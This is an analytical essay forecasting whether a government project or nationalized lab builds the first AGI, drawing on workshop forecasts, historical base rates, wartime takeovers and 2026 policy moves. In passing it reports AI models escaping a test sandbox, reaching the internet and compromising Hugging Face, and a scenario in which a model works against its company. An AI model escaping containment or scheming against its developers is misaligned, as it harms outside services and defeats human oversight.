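Only the government lab and nationalization clearly fit the narrow reading, and together they account for 8%. Some of the 14% for a consortium also belongs there, since that category includes a merger of several labs into one state company. Nobody asked participants how much, so the narrow figure could be anywhere from 8% to 22%.

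The lower end seems more likely. Four participants favored the consortium because the government would not want to pick a winner and would rather use expertise from across the private sector. One added that coordinating companies might not require Congress to spend much money. These are reasons to expect a partnership of private companies. If the state owned the labs in a quarter of consortium cases, the total would be 11.5%.

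That is very close to Metaculus' 12%, but the agreement may be partly luck. The Metaculus forecast covers foreign state-owned developers and any date, while the workshop covered only American success by 2035.

The broad figures are much further apart. The workshop's 34% is about three times the 11% on Metaculus for a government project, and the workshop's professional forecasters still averaged 28%. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* also cites a Metaculus figure of 13% for a government project building "transformative AI". Differences in wording probably explain much of the gap. A Metaculus user may picture a project that officials set up and run, while the IAPS definition also covers a company's own project if the government can stop it and get the model. The workshop's participants also all came from the small AI policy and forecasting community, where government projects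 are a familiar topic.

Participants separately forecast who would control a government-led project. They gave the military or an intelligence agency a 46% chance and a civilian body, such as the Department of Energy, 54%. The policy experts put the chance of military or intelligence control at 53%, and the forecasters put it at 40%.

### The participants' reasons

The main reason for expecting a government-led project was national security. Three participants thought such a project would become more likely if China came close to matching or overtaking American AI. One noted that a congressional commission on China had already called for a Manhattan Project for AGI, and another pointed to the government's long involvement in risky technology.

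On the other side, four participants expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because of pro-market principles or a lack of expertise. Four thought AIR-10 could arrive within several years, before a slow-moving government had a plan. One doubted the government would spend enough to compete with frontier companies.

The arguments against state ownership in particular were stronger. Four participants said government labs were far behind in computing power and especially in talent. One imagined the government overcoming this by banning private AGI research and hiring the people who lost their jobs. Three thought the political climate ruled out nationalization, and one warned that employees might resign in protest. The only reason anyone gave for expecting nationalization was a sudden disaster, and another participant replied that the government would probably know enough about the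 labs' progress to avoid being surprised.

Five of the eleven workshop participants said legal compulsion would become more likely if a military adversary developed very advanced AI, because it would be a quick way to respond. This was the workshop's most common argument. They still gave legal compulsion only a 3% chance. Two participants noted that companies already want to build such systems, so a government would rarely need to force them to start.

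### How far to trust the workshop

The discussion changed few minds. The organizers found that changes to the forecasts were small on average, and the typical interval stayed about 50 points wide. Differences in participants' first forecasts also accounted for 90% of the differences in their final ones (an R² of 0.9), but that alone doesn't show that people kept their views, because the figure would stay high even if everyone had added 20 points.

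Most of the changes were upward. Eight participants raised their overall forecast because of the historical data, which showed more government leadership than most had expected. The two participants with the lowest forecasts also became less certain. One widened their interval from 2–16% to 0–35%, and the other from 0–25% to 1–40%.

The group had only eleven people, so a single answer could noticeably change the results. If one of the five policy experts had answered 30 points lower, the experts' average would have fallen by six points. The organizers got broadly similar results when they combined the answers using three other statistical methods, but no such method can supply the views of people who didn't take part. Those who accepted the invitation may also have taken the idea of a government-led project more seriously than those who didn't.

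The IDEA protocol is too new for anyone to have checked its accuracy over decades, and only two studies have checked Delphi's over that range. Good forecasters have beaten subject experts on questions about the coming year, which is some reason to prefer the forecasters' 28% to the experts' 40%. The one relevant study of longer periods covered slow-moving political variables, unlike AI policy, which has moved quickly.

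### What has changed since

The political climate is less hostile to state ownership than the participants assumed. In June, Fortune (2026) covered President Trump's interest in government stakes in AI companies and Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to collect shares through a tax. Alex Karp, who runs the defense software company Palantir, warned other executives that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" the labs. Karp has an interest in scaring them into cooperating, but a defense contractor would have had little need to give this warning in 2024.

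Patterson and Mallaby's *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that OpenAI then proposed giving the government a 5% stake, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, suggested other AI companies do the same. Anthropic had not done so by early July, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). A 5% stake wouldn't meet either reading of the question, but the proposal makes public ownership of a lab an ordinary subject of negotiation, which should raise the 4% estimate for nationalization a little.

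The government has also become more willing to coerce a lab. During a contract dispute in early 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth warned that he could use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The Pentagon then declared the company a "supply chain risk", a label it had never given an American firm. These actions make the workshop's 3% estimate for legal compulsion look low. They are weaker evidence about government ownership, since the Pentagon was cutting Anthropic off as a supplier.

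According to Astral Codex Ten, a market tracking Anthropic's expected value at its share offering fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion after the designation and recovered within days. Traders gave the designation a 28% chance of surviving in court. It has survived so far, and a federal appeals court upheld it in September.

Rapid progress, however, has strengthened the participants' argument that a government would be too slow, because companies now have systems that some people already call AGI. On Metaculus, the median answer to *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020) was November 2027 when checked in October 2025, and had moved to February 2028 in the second half of 2026. That is still before the median date for AGI as Barnett defines it. This is compatible with an 11% chance that a government project builds AGI first, because a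 project could start before AGI and still not be the first to build it, and it could also consist largely of payments to private companies.

The 4% estimate for a government lab now looks too high, because such a lab would have to start from nothing with less time to catch up. Any increase in the probability of nationalization roughly offsets that decrease, so 8% is still a fair estimate for the two combined. The broad 34% estimate could be a few points higher, because the government is now willing to pressure companies.

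A financial crash could change the odds of nationalization more than another year of politics. In *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, published in The Guardian, Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders (2026) argued for public ownership if investors turn away from the two companies. So far investors have done the opposite, valuing OpenAI at $1.25 trillion in November.

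## How often governments have controlled major inventions

The historical data that raised forecasts at the IAPS workshop showed how often the US government had led past inventions. Forecasters call this frequency a base rate. To estimate it, they choose a reference class, a set of past cases similar to the one they want to predict, and count how often the outcome occurred in those cases. They then adjust for whatever makes the new case unusual.

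Counting how often governments have controlled major inventions is easy, but choosing which inventions to count requires almost all of the judgment. AGI resembles the moon landing in its cost, the computer in its range of uses and the atomic bomb in its military importance. It is also an AI system, and private organizations have developed most of the important AI systems so far. These comparisons are all reasonable, but they give very different estimates of how likely a nationalized organization is to build the first AGI.

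### Technologies since 1880

The researcher Bill Anderson-Samways compiled a list of major technologies from 1880 to 2023. It includes general-purpose technologies, which start with much room for improvement and are eventually used across the whole economy. In a slightly revised version of the list, the US government controlled 7.7 of 27.5 cases, or 28%. The government counts as having controlled a technology if it made at least half of the important decisions about development and deployment just before the technology first succeeded. The electronic digital computer of 1943 counts as one-third government-controlled because several organizations developed it.

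| Group | Cases | Under US government control | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technologies | 27.5 | 7.7 | 28% |
| World wars and Cold War | 15.5 | 5.4 | 35% |
| Peacetime | 12 | 2.3 | 19% |
| Costly projects | 8 | 3 | 38% |
| Cheaper projects | 19.5 | 4.7 | 24% |

The gap between war and peace makes sense, since governments spend more on weapons research when they feel threatened. But it rests on very few cases. If private developers had controlled one more wartime invention and governments one more peacetime invention, both rates would have been 28%. The war years also fall mostly in the middle of the period and the peace years at its two ends, so other changes around 1914 or 1990 could explain the difference.

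A reader who trusts the split can use it to estimate the base rate of government control in different scenarios. Suppose AGI has a 56% chance of arriving within ten years. If the United States and China are in a cold war for those ten years, and there is war or cold war in 30% of later years, the base rate is 30%. If those ten years are peaceful, and there is war or cold war in 20% of later years, the base rate is 20%. So even if the split is trusted, relations with China change the base rate by only ten percentage points.

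Cost seems more relevant to AGI. A project on the list counts as costly if it took a share of US GDP equivalent to more than $1 billion today. Eight projects did, and the government controlled three of them (38%). With so few cases, a standard 95% interval for the underlying rate runs from about 9% to 76%. Reclassifying who controlled one of the eight projects would change the 38% to 25% or 50%.

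AGI will probably be expensive to build, so one could count each costly project three times. Government control then accounts for 9 of 24 costly cases and 4.7 of 19.5 cheaper ones, or 13.7 of 43.5 (31%) overall. The extra weight raises the overall rate by only three points, and the costly cases still come from only eight projects. With this weighting, reclassifying one of those projects would move the overall rate to about 25% or 38%.

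The list also separates inventions that government employees completed (22% of all cases) from those that contractors completed for the government (6%). The first figure is probably too high to use as a base rate for state ownership, because the list counts the staff of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, as government employees despite their other affiliations. A University of Pennsylvania team built ENIAC, an early computer, under a military contract, but the list counts that team as academic. If the bomb is a single case, moving it to the contractor group would change the figures to 18% and 10%.

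A harder problem is deciding when someone has invented a technology. The list credits the airplane to the Wright brothers, who had no government affiliation at the time. By the same logic, AI would be credited to the researchers who devised the first neural networks in the 1940s and 1950s, which would not help predict who builds AGI. The entries also vary in scope. All of nanotechnology counts as one case, and so does a method for changing which hosts a virus can infect. The list omits the gene-editing tool CRISPR and the F-35 fighter. The 28% figure is therefore a rough starting point and is not accurate to the nearest percentage point.

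### Thirty-five American inventions

*The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the source of the different dataset that the workshop participants saw, counts 35 innovations, all developed in the United States, and applies the IAPS test for a government-led project to each. Leaving out foreign inventions tends to raise the rate of government control. For example, Anderson-Samways lists the automobile as not controlled by the US government, but IAPS excludes it because it was invented abroad. Unlike the 28%, which covers major technologies invented anywhere, the IAPS figures apply to AGI only if it is first built in the United States.

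| Reference class | Government-led | Which cases it includes |
|---|---|---|
| Megaprojects | 78% | Projects that cost more than 0.1% of US GDP in the years they ran |
| Ambitious science and engineering | 63% | Feasible but difficult technologies that a serious field was explicitly trying to build |
| Dual-use technologies | 57% | Technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses |
| General-purpose technologies | 40% | Technologies with many uses and effects across the economy |
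| Past AI systems | 23% | US models with over 1,000 citations that Epoch AI considers historically significant |

The megaproject figure is the least useful of the five. Few companies in the past could spend 0.1% of GDP on one project, so most projects of that size were bound to be government ones. Today 0.1% of US GDP is about $30 billion, and OpenAI is spending $50 billion on computing this year, so a private AGI project could qualify as a megaproject. Yet among the participants who said which class had changed their minds, three named megaprojects, two named dual-use technologies and one named ambitious science.

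Past AI systems are the closest match to AGI, because they come from the same field and partly from the same companies. But most of them had little military value when they appeared, so the government had no strong reason to lead the work. A fair base rate for American AGI is probably above 23%, but a rate as high as the 57% for dual-use technologies is hard to justify, because that class doesn't account for how far ahead AI companies already are.

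IAPS also gave participants a tool for setting their own weights on the classes. It uses a statistical regression to estimate how much each feature, such as high cost or dual use, raises or lowers the chance of government leadership. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports that, with all five weights set to 1, the tool gives a 59% chance that the government leads the project, with a 90% interval from 21% to 88%. A simple average of the five classes is 52%. The participants' final average was 34%, so they evidently thought AI differed from most of these precedents.

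The classes also suggest a 77% chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project. Workshop participants estimated 46%, but they might have gone higher if they had seen the 77% figure, which IAPS had not yet calculated.

None of the 35 cases was a nationalization in the IAPS sense. The government usually worked through consortia or private contractors. The true rate could still be above zero. If 4% of such projects ended in nationalization, as the workshop estimated for AI, there would be about a one in four chance of finding none in 35 cases. At 8%, the chance would be about one in twenty. The data are therefore consistent with the workshop's 4% estimate, but a much higher figure is hard to defend unless AI gives the government new reasons to seize a project.

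### The Manhattan Project

The atomic bomb is the usual model for a state AGI project, but the research behind it began outside the government. Gosling (2010), in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, describes the government's slow start. President Franklin Roosevelt set up a committee on uranium in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that atomic bombs were conceivable and that Germany was probably supporting the research. The government's first payment, in February 1940, was $6,000. In 1939 and 1940, academic scientists did most of the work in university laboratories, mainly with money from private foundations.

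In July 1941, a British report argued that an atomic bomb could be ready in about two years. That October, Roosevelt told his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, to find out whether the United States could build one and at what cost, but not to begin production without his approval. The Army took over in 1942 because the work required secrecy and huge factories. That December, Roosevelt approved a plan that included $500 million of spending, up from $6,000 less than three years earlier. Gosling finds that no single decision created the project.

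Companies and universities still did much of the work. The Army's General Leslie Groves persuaded the chemical company DuPont to take on the plutonium plant, although DuPont's managers thought mass production of plutonium by 1945 was unlikely. The Chicago scientists who had developed the process were disappointed that a private firm would build and run the plant. Research continued at universities including Columbia and Berkeley. IAPS treats the project as a model for a government-led consortium.

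By the end of World War II, the Manhattan Project had cost about $2.2 billion, or around 0.3% of US GDP over 1943–45. Berg and Ho (2025) estimate in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?* that its annual spending peaked at 0.4% of GDP, which would be about $122 billion a year today. NASA received about twice that share of GDP at the height of the Apollo program.

The US Congress created a formal state monopoly on fissionable material only after the atomic bomb existed. The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* made a new Atomic Energy Commission the sole owner of all plants for producing fissionable material (plutonium, enriched uranium and similar substances), except research facilities too small to produce enough for a bomb within a reasonable time. All fissionable material became the Commission's property, and existing owners were owed "just compensation". The Commission could later extend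 the definition to new materials.

Even with this monopoly, companies could run the Commission's plants under contract. The bomb still counts as state-built under the narrow reading, just as an AGI from Livermore would. A similar law for AI could make every model above some level of ability government property. But if Congress waited as long as it did with the bomb, the law would come too late to affect who built the first AGI.

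### Where AI differs from the bomb

When the US government planned the atomic bomb in 1942, no company had a bomb business, and the state was the only possible customer. AI companies already have a working product, large revenues and investors who expect those revenues to grow. A government that wants AGI therefore has to buy these companies out, force them to cooperate or compete with them.

Private spending has also reached a scale that only states could once afford. In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, Levin and Maas (2020) imagined a Manhattan-style AGI project with 10 to 100 times the resources of projects at the time. They estimated the cost at roughly $80 billion a year and thought it effectively beyond the private sector. Six years later, world spending on AI chips and data centers is approaching $1 trillion a year. A government that spent the same share of GDP as the Manhattan Project did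 at its peak would have less than two and a half times OpenAI's computing budget for 2026.

A government might therefore gain more by pooling what companies already have than by spending its own money. Berg and Ho estimated in mid-2025 that bringing American AI computing under one organization would give the largest project four or five times as much computing power. The Manhattan Project had to build its factories from scratch, whereas an AI project could start with existing data centers. That makes a late start more practical, but the government would need the companies' cooperation or a way to compel it.

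How much government funding speeds up an invention also depends on when it arrives. Levin and Maas point out that the US government could have spent 40% of GDP on nuclear physics in 1932 and probably still not had a bomb by 1935, because the basic science was missing. By 1942, scientists had divided the problem into parts, such as separating isotopes, that many teams could work on at once. Levin and Maas call this stage, when a huge increase in funding can greatly shorten the remaining work, the "runway".

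The US government has already tried to build something like AGI too early. From 1983 to 1993, its defense research agency, DARPA, spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, when researchers had little idea what AGI would take. In 2020, Levin and Maas thought the field had probably not reached the point where a massive project could greatly speed up AGI, partly because no lab had attracted even multibillion-dollar annual funding. By that standard, the field has now reached it, but investors acted before the government did.

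An AI project would also be easier to spread out than the Manhattan Project, which gathered leading scientists at a remote site, because computing can take place in many locations. Levin and Maas suggest that a government could secretly support private companies instead. This makes it more practical for a state to direct the work without owning it than it was for the atomic bomb.

These differences mostly make the bomb a poor precedent for state ownership of AGI. The main exception is that AGI could be useful in almost every part of war and the economy, so a government that took it seriously might spend far more than 0.4% of GDP.

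### Taking over a working industry

A government that nationalized an AI lab would be taking over an operating company, which is a different task from inventing something. The United States has seized companies many times, mostly in wartime, and very quickly. A dataset of inventions does not include these takeovers, so the absence of nationalizations there is weak evidence of how readily the government seizes companies in an emergency.

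Radio came under government control the fastest. A 1912 law let the president close or take over radio stations in wartime, and Woodrow Wilson used it on the day the United States entered the First World War in April 1917. *The Wires Go to War* (Janson and Yoo, 2013) reports that the Navy absorbed more than 50 commercial stations and shut the rest. Rival companies held patents that blocked one another's work, so the government protected manufacturers from patent lawsuits. The Navy also bought radio companies' assets.

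The government took longer to seize the railroads because it first tried to coordinate the private companies. Congress had authorized a wartime takeover in 1916 (National Constitution Center, *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*). By late 1917, war traffic had brought the system close to collapse. Wilson proclaimed the takeover on December 26 (Woodrow Wilson Presidential Library, *Government Assumption of Control of Transportation Systems*, 1917), and the government took possession at noon two days later. It then directed some 360,000 miles of track and more than two million workers, according to *U.S. Government Seizes Railroads*.

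Railroads made up about a twelfth of the US economy when the government took them over, so size alone did not deter it. Hanna's *A History of Nationalization in the United States 1917–2009* explains that the government paid the companies their average operating income from the three years before the takeover, which largely bought off their opposition. This was the largest takeover in American history, but it would not count as nationalization under the narrow reading of the AGI question, because the government ran the railroads while the companies kept legal title to their property.

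Railroads and radio both returned to private hands after World War I, though people in government wanted to keep them. Railroad unions proposed permanent public ownership, but shippers resented higher rates, and the companies got their lines back on March 1, 1920, after 26 months. The Navy asked Congress for permanent control of radio in 1918 and 1919 and failed both times. It still refused to return the business to American Marconi, which it thought was under British control. Instead, it helped create the Radio Corporation of America (RCA), whose charter limited foreigners to 20% of the shares. A government worried about who owns an AI lab could similarly arrange a transfer to a different private owner rather than keep the lab itself.

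The government also ran the telephone system for a year from the summer of 1918. Wilson took it over six days after signing the resolution that authorized him to do so, again leaving the companies' ownership in place. Janson and Yoo attribute the system's return to the companies partly to the government's failure to control costs, and argue that state operation works best where technology is stable and needs little new investment. Frontier AI changes quickly and needs heavy investment, which gives officials a reason to leave the companies in charge if they have time to consider the choice.

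Takeovers became almost routine in the Second World War. Hanna cites a government study that found the state was seizing about one plant a week in the three months before Japan's defeat, usually because of labor disputes. Most of these takeovers changed little. When the government seized the railroads in December 1943 to prevent a strike, it commissioned railroad presidents as colonels, put them in charge of the regions and gave the lines back after 19 days. Harry Truman continued the practice after the war, until the Supreme Court ruled against his 1952 seizure of the steel mills.

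The US government took actual ownership of companies mainly when their owners were foreign enemies. During the Second World War it took control of 17 American subsidiaries of companies from hostile countries, including majority stakes in 15. It kept the companies for a median of seven years, and held the chemical company General Aniline & Film until 1965. According to Hanna, who is openly sympathetic to public ownership, they generally performed well. The leading US AI labs are American companies, so a president could not use this route to take one over.

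A government takeover as short as that of the US railroads in 1917 could cover the last two years of AGI's development, and reversing it later wouldn't change whether the organization was nationalized when it built AGI. But if the US government again let the owners keep their shares, the project could count as nationalized only under the broad reading of the term.

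## The argument that a government will take over AGI development

Base rates show how often governments led past inventions. People who expect a takeover of AI argue that AGI will give governments a much stronger reason to step in than most of those inventions did. Their argument has four premises:

1. AGI will decide which countries hold military and economic power.
2. Officials will see this before anyone has built it.
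3. They will not leave so much power in private hands.
4. They will therefore bring development inside the state.

All of this also has to happen before a company finishes AGI.

### Aschenbrenner's prediction

The best-known version of the argument is in *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, where Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted a government AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He expected the government to move slowly and then very fast, as it did in early 2020, when Congress went from largely ignoring Covid-19 to spending more than 10% of GDP on it within weeks. In his scenario, the leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would pay trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

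Aschenbrenner thought the labs might end up with the kind of relationship that Boeing and Lockheed Martin have with the Defense Department, perhaps through a joint venture with the government and the big cloud companies. He doesn't insist on state ownership, so even if his prediction came true in full, the answer under the narrow reading could still be no.

| What Aschenbrenner expected | Where things stood in December 2026 |
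|---|---|
| AI beats people with PhDs at raw problem-solving by 2025 or 2026 | Correct, at least in mathematics |
| A frightening demonstration, such as AI hacking important systems by itself | Largely happened in July 2026 |
| Washington asks, around 2026 or 2027, whether it needs an AGI Manhattan Project | A commission that advises Congress called for one in 2024 |
| The leading labs merge into a national effort | No merger, and OpenAI and Anthropic are raising money separately |
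| Congress spends trillions on chips and power | No, companies are paying for most of the data centers |
| The core researchers move to a secure site between late 2026 and 2028 | Not yet, with two years left |

According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, OpenAI disclosed in late July that models it was testing had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI later acknowledged that the models had accessed four other services.

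So Aschenbrenner's predictions about the technology have held up much better than his predictions about the government. The closest thing to a state project is the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program that uses AI for scientific research. In June 2026, Axios reported that Darío Gil, the official in charge, still needed Congress to provide more research money and to pass a law that would make the program last. Aschenbrenner predicted a far larger project, with trillions of dollars and a secret site. But he said the change would be abrupt, and his forecast runs to the end of 2028, so two years without it don't refute him.

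*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues published in April 2025, tells a similar story month by month, but its American government does much less. A fictional company called OpenBrain announces AGI in July 2027, by which time officials have tightened its security but left its managers in charge. In October, a leaked memo reveals that OpenBrain's newest model may be working against the company, and the government sets up a joint committee with the company's leaders to oversee the work. The White House considers replacing the chief executive but backs off when employees protest. OpenBrain's AGI would probably count as private under both readings. A scenario isn't evidence of what will happen, but these writers expected AGI within a few years and a badly frightened government, and still didn't find a takeover before AGI the most natural story to tell.

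### Premise 1: AGI will decide who holds power

Aschenbrenner's case is mostly about war. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to make the whole US arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and he thinks a lead of a few months could decide a conflict. His case applies to AGI only if AGI leads to superintelligence quickly, which he and many people at the AI labs expect.

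The best evidence so far comes from hacking. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from the general public because it is good at finding software flaws, and gave it only to selected companies and organizations responsible for critical software. The Cairo Review argues that Anthropic thereby conceded the central premise behind state control, that some abilities are too consequential for an ordinary product launch.

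Jensen Huang of Nvidia rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons. Nvidia's chips also run video games, logistics and medical imaging, and he says he recommends them to his family but wouldn't recommend an atomic bomb. Huang would lose sales if governments treated chips like uranium, but he is right that AI has far more civilian uses than the bomb did. Keeping AI from civilians would cost the economy a great deal, and a government that cares about economic power has to consider that cost.

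Others doubted that AGI was close. Kannegieter (2024) argued in the legal publication Lawfare that Aschenbrenner's timeline rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The objection was reasonable in August 2024, but progress since then has mostly supported Aschenbrenner's timeline.

Premise 1 is the safest of the four because officials only have to believe it for a takeover to happen, whether or not it is true. Lab leaders keep encouraging them to believe it. The Cairo Review points out that the case for government authority over the labs gets stronger each time a lab leader compares advanced AI to nuclear weapons.

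### Premise 2: Officials will see it coming

In November 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that Congress fund a program like the Manhattan Project, "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI (quoted in The Washington Times, 2024). This was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's annual report.

A government can acquire something by signing a contract, and the commission stressed partnerships with companies, so its program would have met the broad reading at most. The Obsolete Newsletter, which covers AI and geopolitics, also criticized the commission's reasoning, calling the evidence for a race with China "threadbare". Congress hasn't created the program. Axios (2025) interviewed two of the commissioners the following February and found that both parties were eager to beat China, but that the Trump administration and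 Congress planned little regulation of AI companies.

U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. The bill would have the Energy Department test advanced models and draw up options for oversight, "including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case superintelligence seems likely to arise.

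The bill's immediate effect would be to make developers hand over code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) when the department needs them for its tests. Anyone who refused, or who deployed a model without complying, would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The department could get a copy of a model this way, but it could not start or stop training, so the project would still be private under the IAPS definition.

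However, the bill's definition of superintelligence is broad enough to cover many versions of AGI. A system qualifies if it can work on its own for long stretches, match people in most domains, and potentially change itself in ways that could escape human control. Officials following the bill would therefore have to consider nationalization before AGI arrived or around the same time.

The Cairo Review attributes the phrase about nationalization to a draft by Senator Marsha Blackburn, but it appeared first in Hawley and Blumenthal's bill. Blackburn became a cosponsor of that bill in March 2026, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *New Cosponsor Added for S 2938* (2026). That same week she released her own draft, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which Axios' *Blackburn rolls out updated AI plan in bid to lead Trump's agenda* (2026) describes as a bid to shape the administration's policy.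 Her draft would also have the Energy Department study the nationalization of AI labs, which *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, objects to.

Hawley and Blumenthal's bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, and as of June 2026, Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 2938*, listed no further action. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Even if a new Congress passed it quickly, the Energy Department would have 360 days to submit its first detailed recommendations, so they could easily arrive as late as 2028.

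A few officials have seen AGI coming, but it's much less clear that the government will know when to act. The Cairo Review expects no single moment like the first atomic test in New Mexico, because AI that improves itself will probably arrive gradually. Officials would then face a series of improving models, and experts would disagree about each one. This may already have happened with GPT-6 Astra. If people later decide that it was the first AGI, officials had years of warning and still left it with a private company.

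Aschenbrenner's own examples also support his argument less than they seem to. He admits that the government was late with Covid-19 and the atomic bomb, and he expects it to be late again. No private company was trying to build an atomic bomb, so the government's delay did not let one get there first. But AI companies will keep working while the government decides what to do, so a delay could let one of them build AGI first.

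### Premise 3: Officials will not leave it in private hands

Aschenbrenner's simplest reason is that no democracy would let a chief executive command a nuclear arsenal, and he thinks superintelligence will be at least as powerful as a nuclear arsenal. He doesn't trust the labs' unusual boards and charters to restrain anyone, because they "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI's board, which fired Sam Altman in 2023 and reinstated him within days.

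He also argues that a private company can't keep its models safe from Chinese spies, and that this alone would justify a government project. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) makes the same case after a year of research into how such a project might work. It says China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs, but warns that a national project would also be hard to set up and secure.

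The government has had security failures of its own. The Foundation for American Innovation counts 159 successful cyber intrusions at the Energy Department between 2010 and 2014. In July 2025, foreign hackers breached a Kansas City plant that makes about 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner would answer that a serious government project would have vetted staff, guarded buildings and help from the intelligence agencies, which no startup can provide by itself. That's fair, but the agencies could give a company much of this help without the government owning it.

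The US government has already shown that it won't let AI companies make every decision. It restricted access to Claude Fable 5, and it punished Anthropic for refusing certain military uses of its models. But both disputes were over particular decisions, and the government let Anthropic keep its models both times.

The most serious objection to premise 3 is that many politicians fear a state AI more than a private one. In Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*, David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, warns that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that he thinks is already under way. He worries that officials could use a central government AI to watch Americans, rewrite history and punish conservatives. Any politician who expects to lose an election someday has a similar reason to oppose government control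 of AGI. The other party would inherit the AGI, as it would the nuclear arsenal, but could also use it to decide what voters read.

Trump still spoke favorably of a "partnership" with the AI companies later on the day of Sacks's warning. The two men disagreed more about shares and dividends than about who should run the labs, so Trump's remark is weak evidence of whether he would want the government to build AGI itself.

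### Who expects nationalization, and who wants it

Altman has been open to the idea. In early 2026 he said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. He had wondered more than once whether the government would nationalize AI companies, and said he didn't know. This is weak evidence that a takeover will happen, but it suggests that the head of one leading lab might not fight it to the end.

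Alex Karp of Palantir has repeatedly predicted nationalization, each time for a different reason. In March, he argued that Silicon Valley was inviting it by threatening white-collar jobs while refusing to help the military. In June, he told CNBC that full nationalization would be the left's mainstream position within two years (Constantin 2026, *Palantir's Karp says Sanders will regret only asking for 50% of AI companies*). By September, he was concerned that AI companies could face unlimited claims for damages unless the government takes on more of the risk (Stenlund 2026, *Palantir-vd:ns radikala lösning*).

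That month Karp also suggested that major labs might beg Washington to nationalize them instead of going public, according to Prior (2026) in the Foreign Policy Journal. Anthropic filed to go public about five weeks later. A lab with many willing investors has no reason to seek nationalization, although a very large lawsuit or a market crash could change that.

On the left, the journalist Spencer Ackerman has gone further than Sanders, who asked for half of each company. Ackerman's *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026) calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs shouldn't control. Many readers thought he was proposing a bailout, so he explained in a second piece, *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), that the owners should get nothing and that the government could use the Defense Production Act to take the companies. He wrote that he wanted the American left to "get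 comfortable" with taking industries from their owners, and noted that none of the books that had inspired him proposed nationalization. So Karp's forecast about the left had not come true by November 2026, though its deadline is mid-2028.

In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the free-market think tank R Street Institute, Adam Thierer opposes government shareholdings in AI companies as well as full ownership. He thinks competition is how an industry finds out which ideas work, and that officials who co-owned AI systems would end up choosing which firms and technical approaches to support. He prefers broad taxes and general regulation.

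Thierer also warns that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for sweeping political control. If such calls always come, hearing them about AI should raise forecasters' estimates of the probability of nationalization only slightly.

### Four triggers

The Cairo Review identifies four developments that could push the US government into much deeper involvement. Some of them have already happened in part.

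The first is a model that crosses a widely recognized threshold, for example in hacking, biology or independent research, especially if the lab admits that a general release would be unsafe. Mythos was an early case. The government responded by setting up a voluntary arrangement for examining models before release and later by restricting Fable 5, but it did not try to acquire Anthropic.

The second trigger is a loss of visibility, in which officials learn of a big training run or a jump in ability too late, or can't evaluate it themselves. This has happened only in a loose sense. When OpenAI's models escaped, the company lost control of its own test and outsiders suffered for it. But the trigger concerns what the government can see, which the voluntary arrangement has probably improved.

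The third trigger, military dependence, is further along. The Cairo Review reports that Anthropic has placed engineers inside the National Security Agency to help with cyber operations against China. An agency that relies on a model this heavily will want a guarantee that no company can switch it off. Yet the Pentagon was willing to drop Anthropic as a supplier, which suggests it thought it could manage without Claude. The military can depend on frontier AI without depending on any one company, because it has several labs to choose from.

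The fourth trigger would be a geopolitical shock, such as a Chinese breakthrough or proof that a rival had combined frontier models with its military in a threatening way. No such shock is publicly known yet. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese labs are deeply involved in China's military industry. Such a shock is probably the greatest threat to private ownership, because it could persuade both parties at once and leave little time for subtler measures.

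Even if all four occurred, the next steps, according to the analysis, would probably be classified development work, government priority for chips and power, and secure facilities for certain models, rather than nationalization. Outright ownership would become a serious option only if those arrangements failed or a crisis overwhelmed them.

### Premise 4: They will bring development inside the state

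Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3, because officials can refuse to leave AGI under a company's sole control without wanting to build it themselves.

Governments could also ban superintelligence. In June 2026, Sanders wanted the government to own half of the large AI companies, partly so that it could block harmful decisions. In September, he proposed to outlaw superintelligence. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from his Senate office describes a new agency that would monitor frontier models, supervise the removal of dangerous abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. According to MeriTalk, individuals who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, much like people who unlawfully develop nuclear weapons. His office justified the bill partly by pointing to the models that had escaped from OpenAI's test. Someone who accepts premise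 4 would expect that incident to lead to a government takeover of AI, but Sanders, a socialist, responded by proposing a ban.

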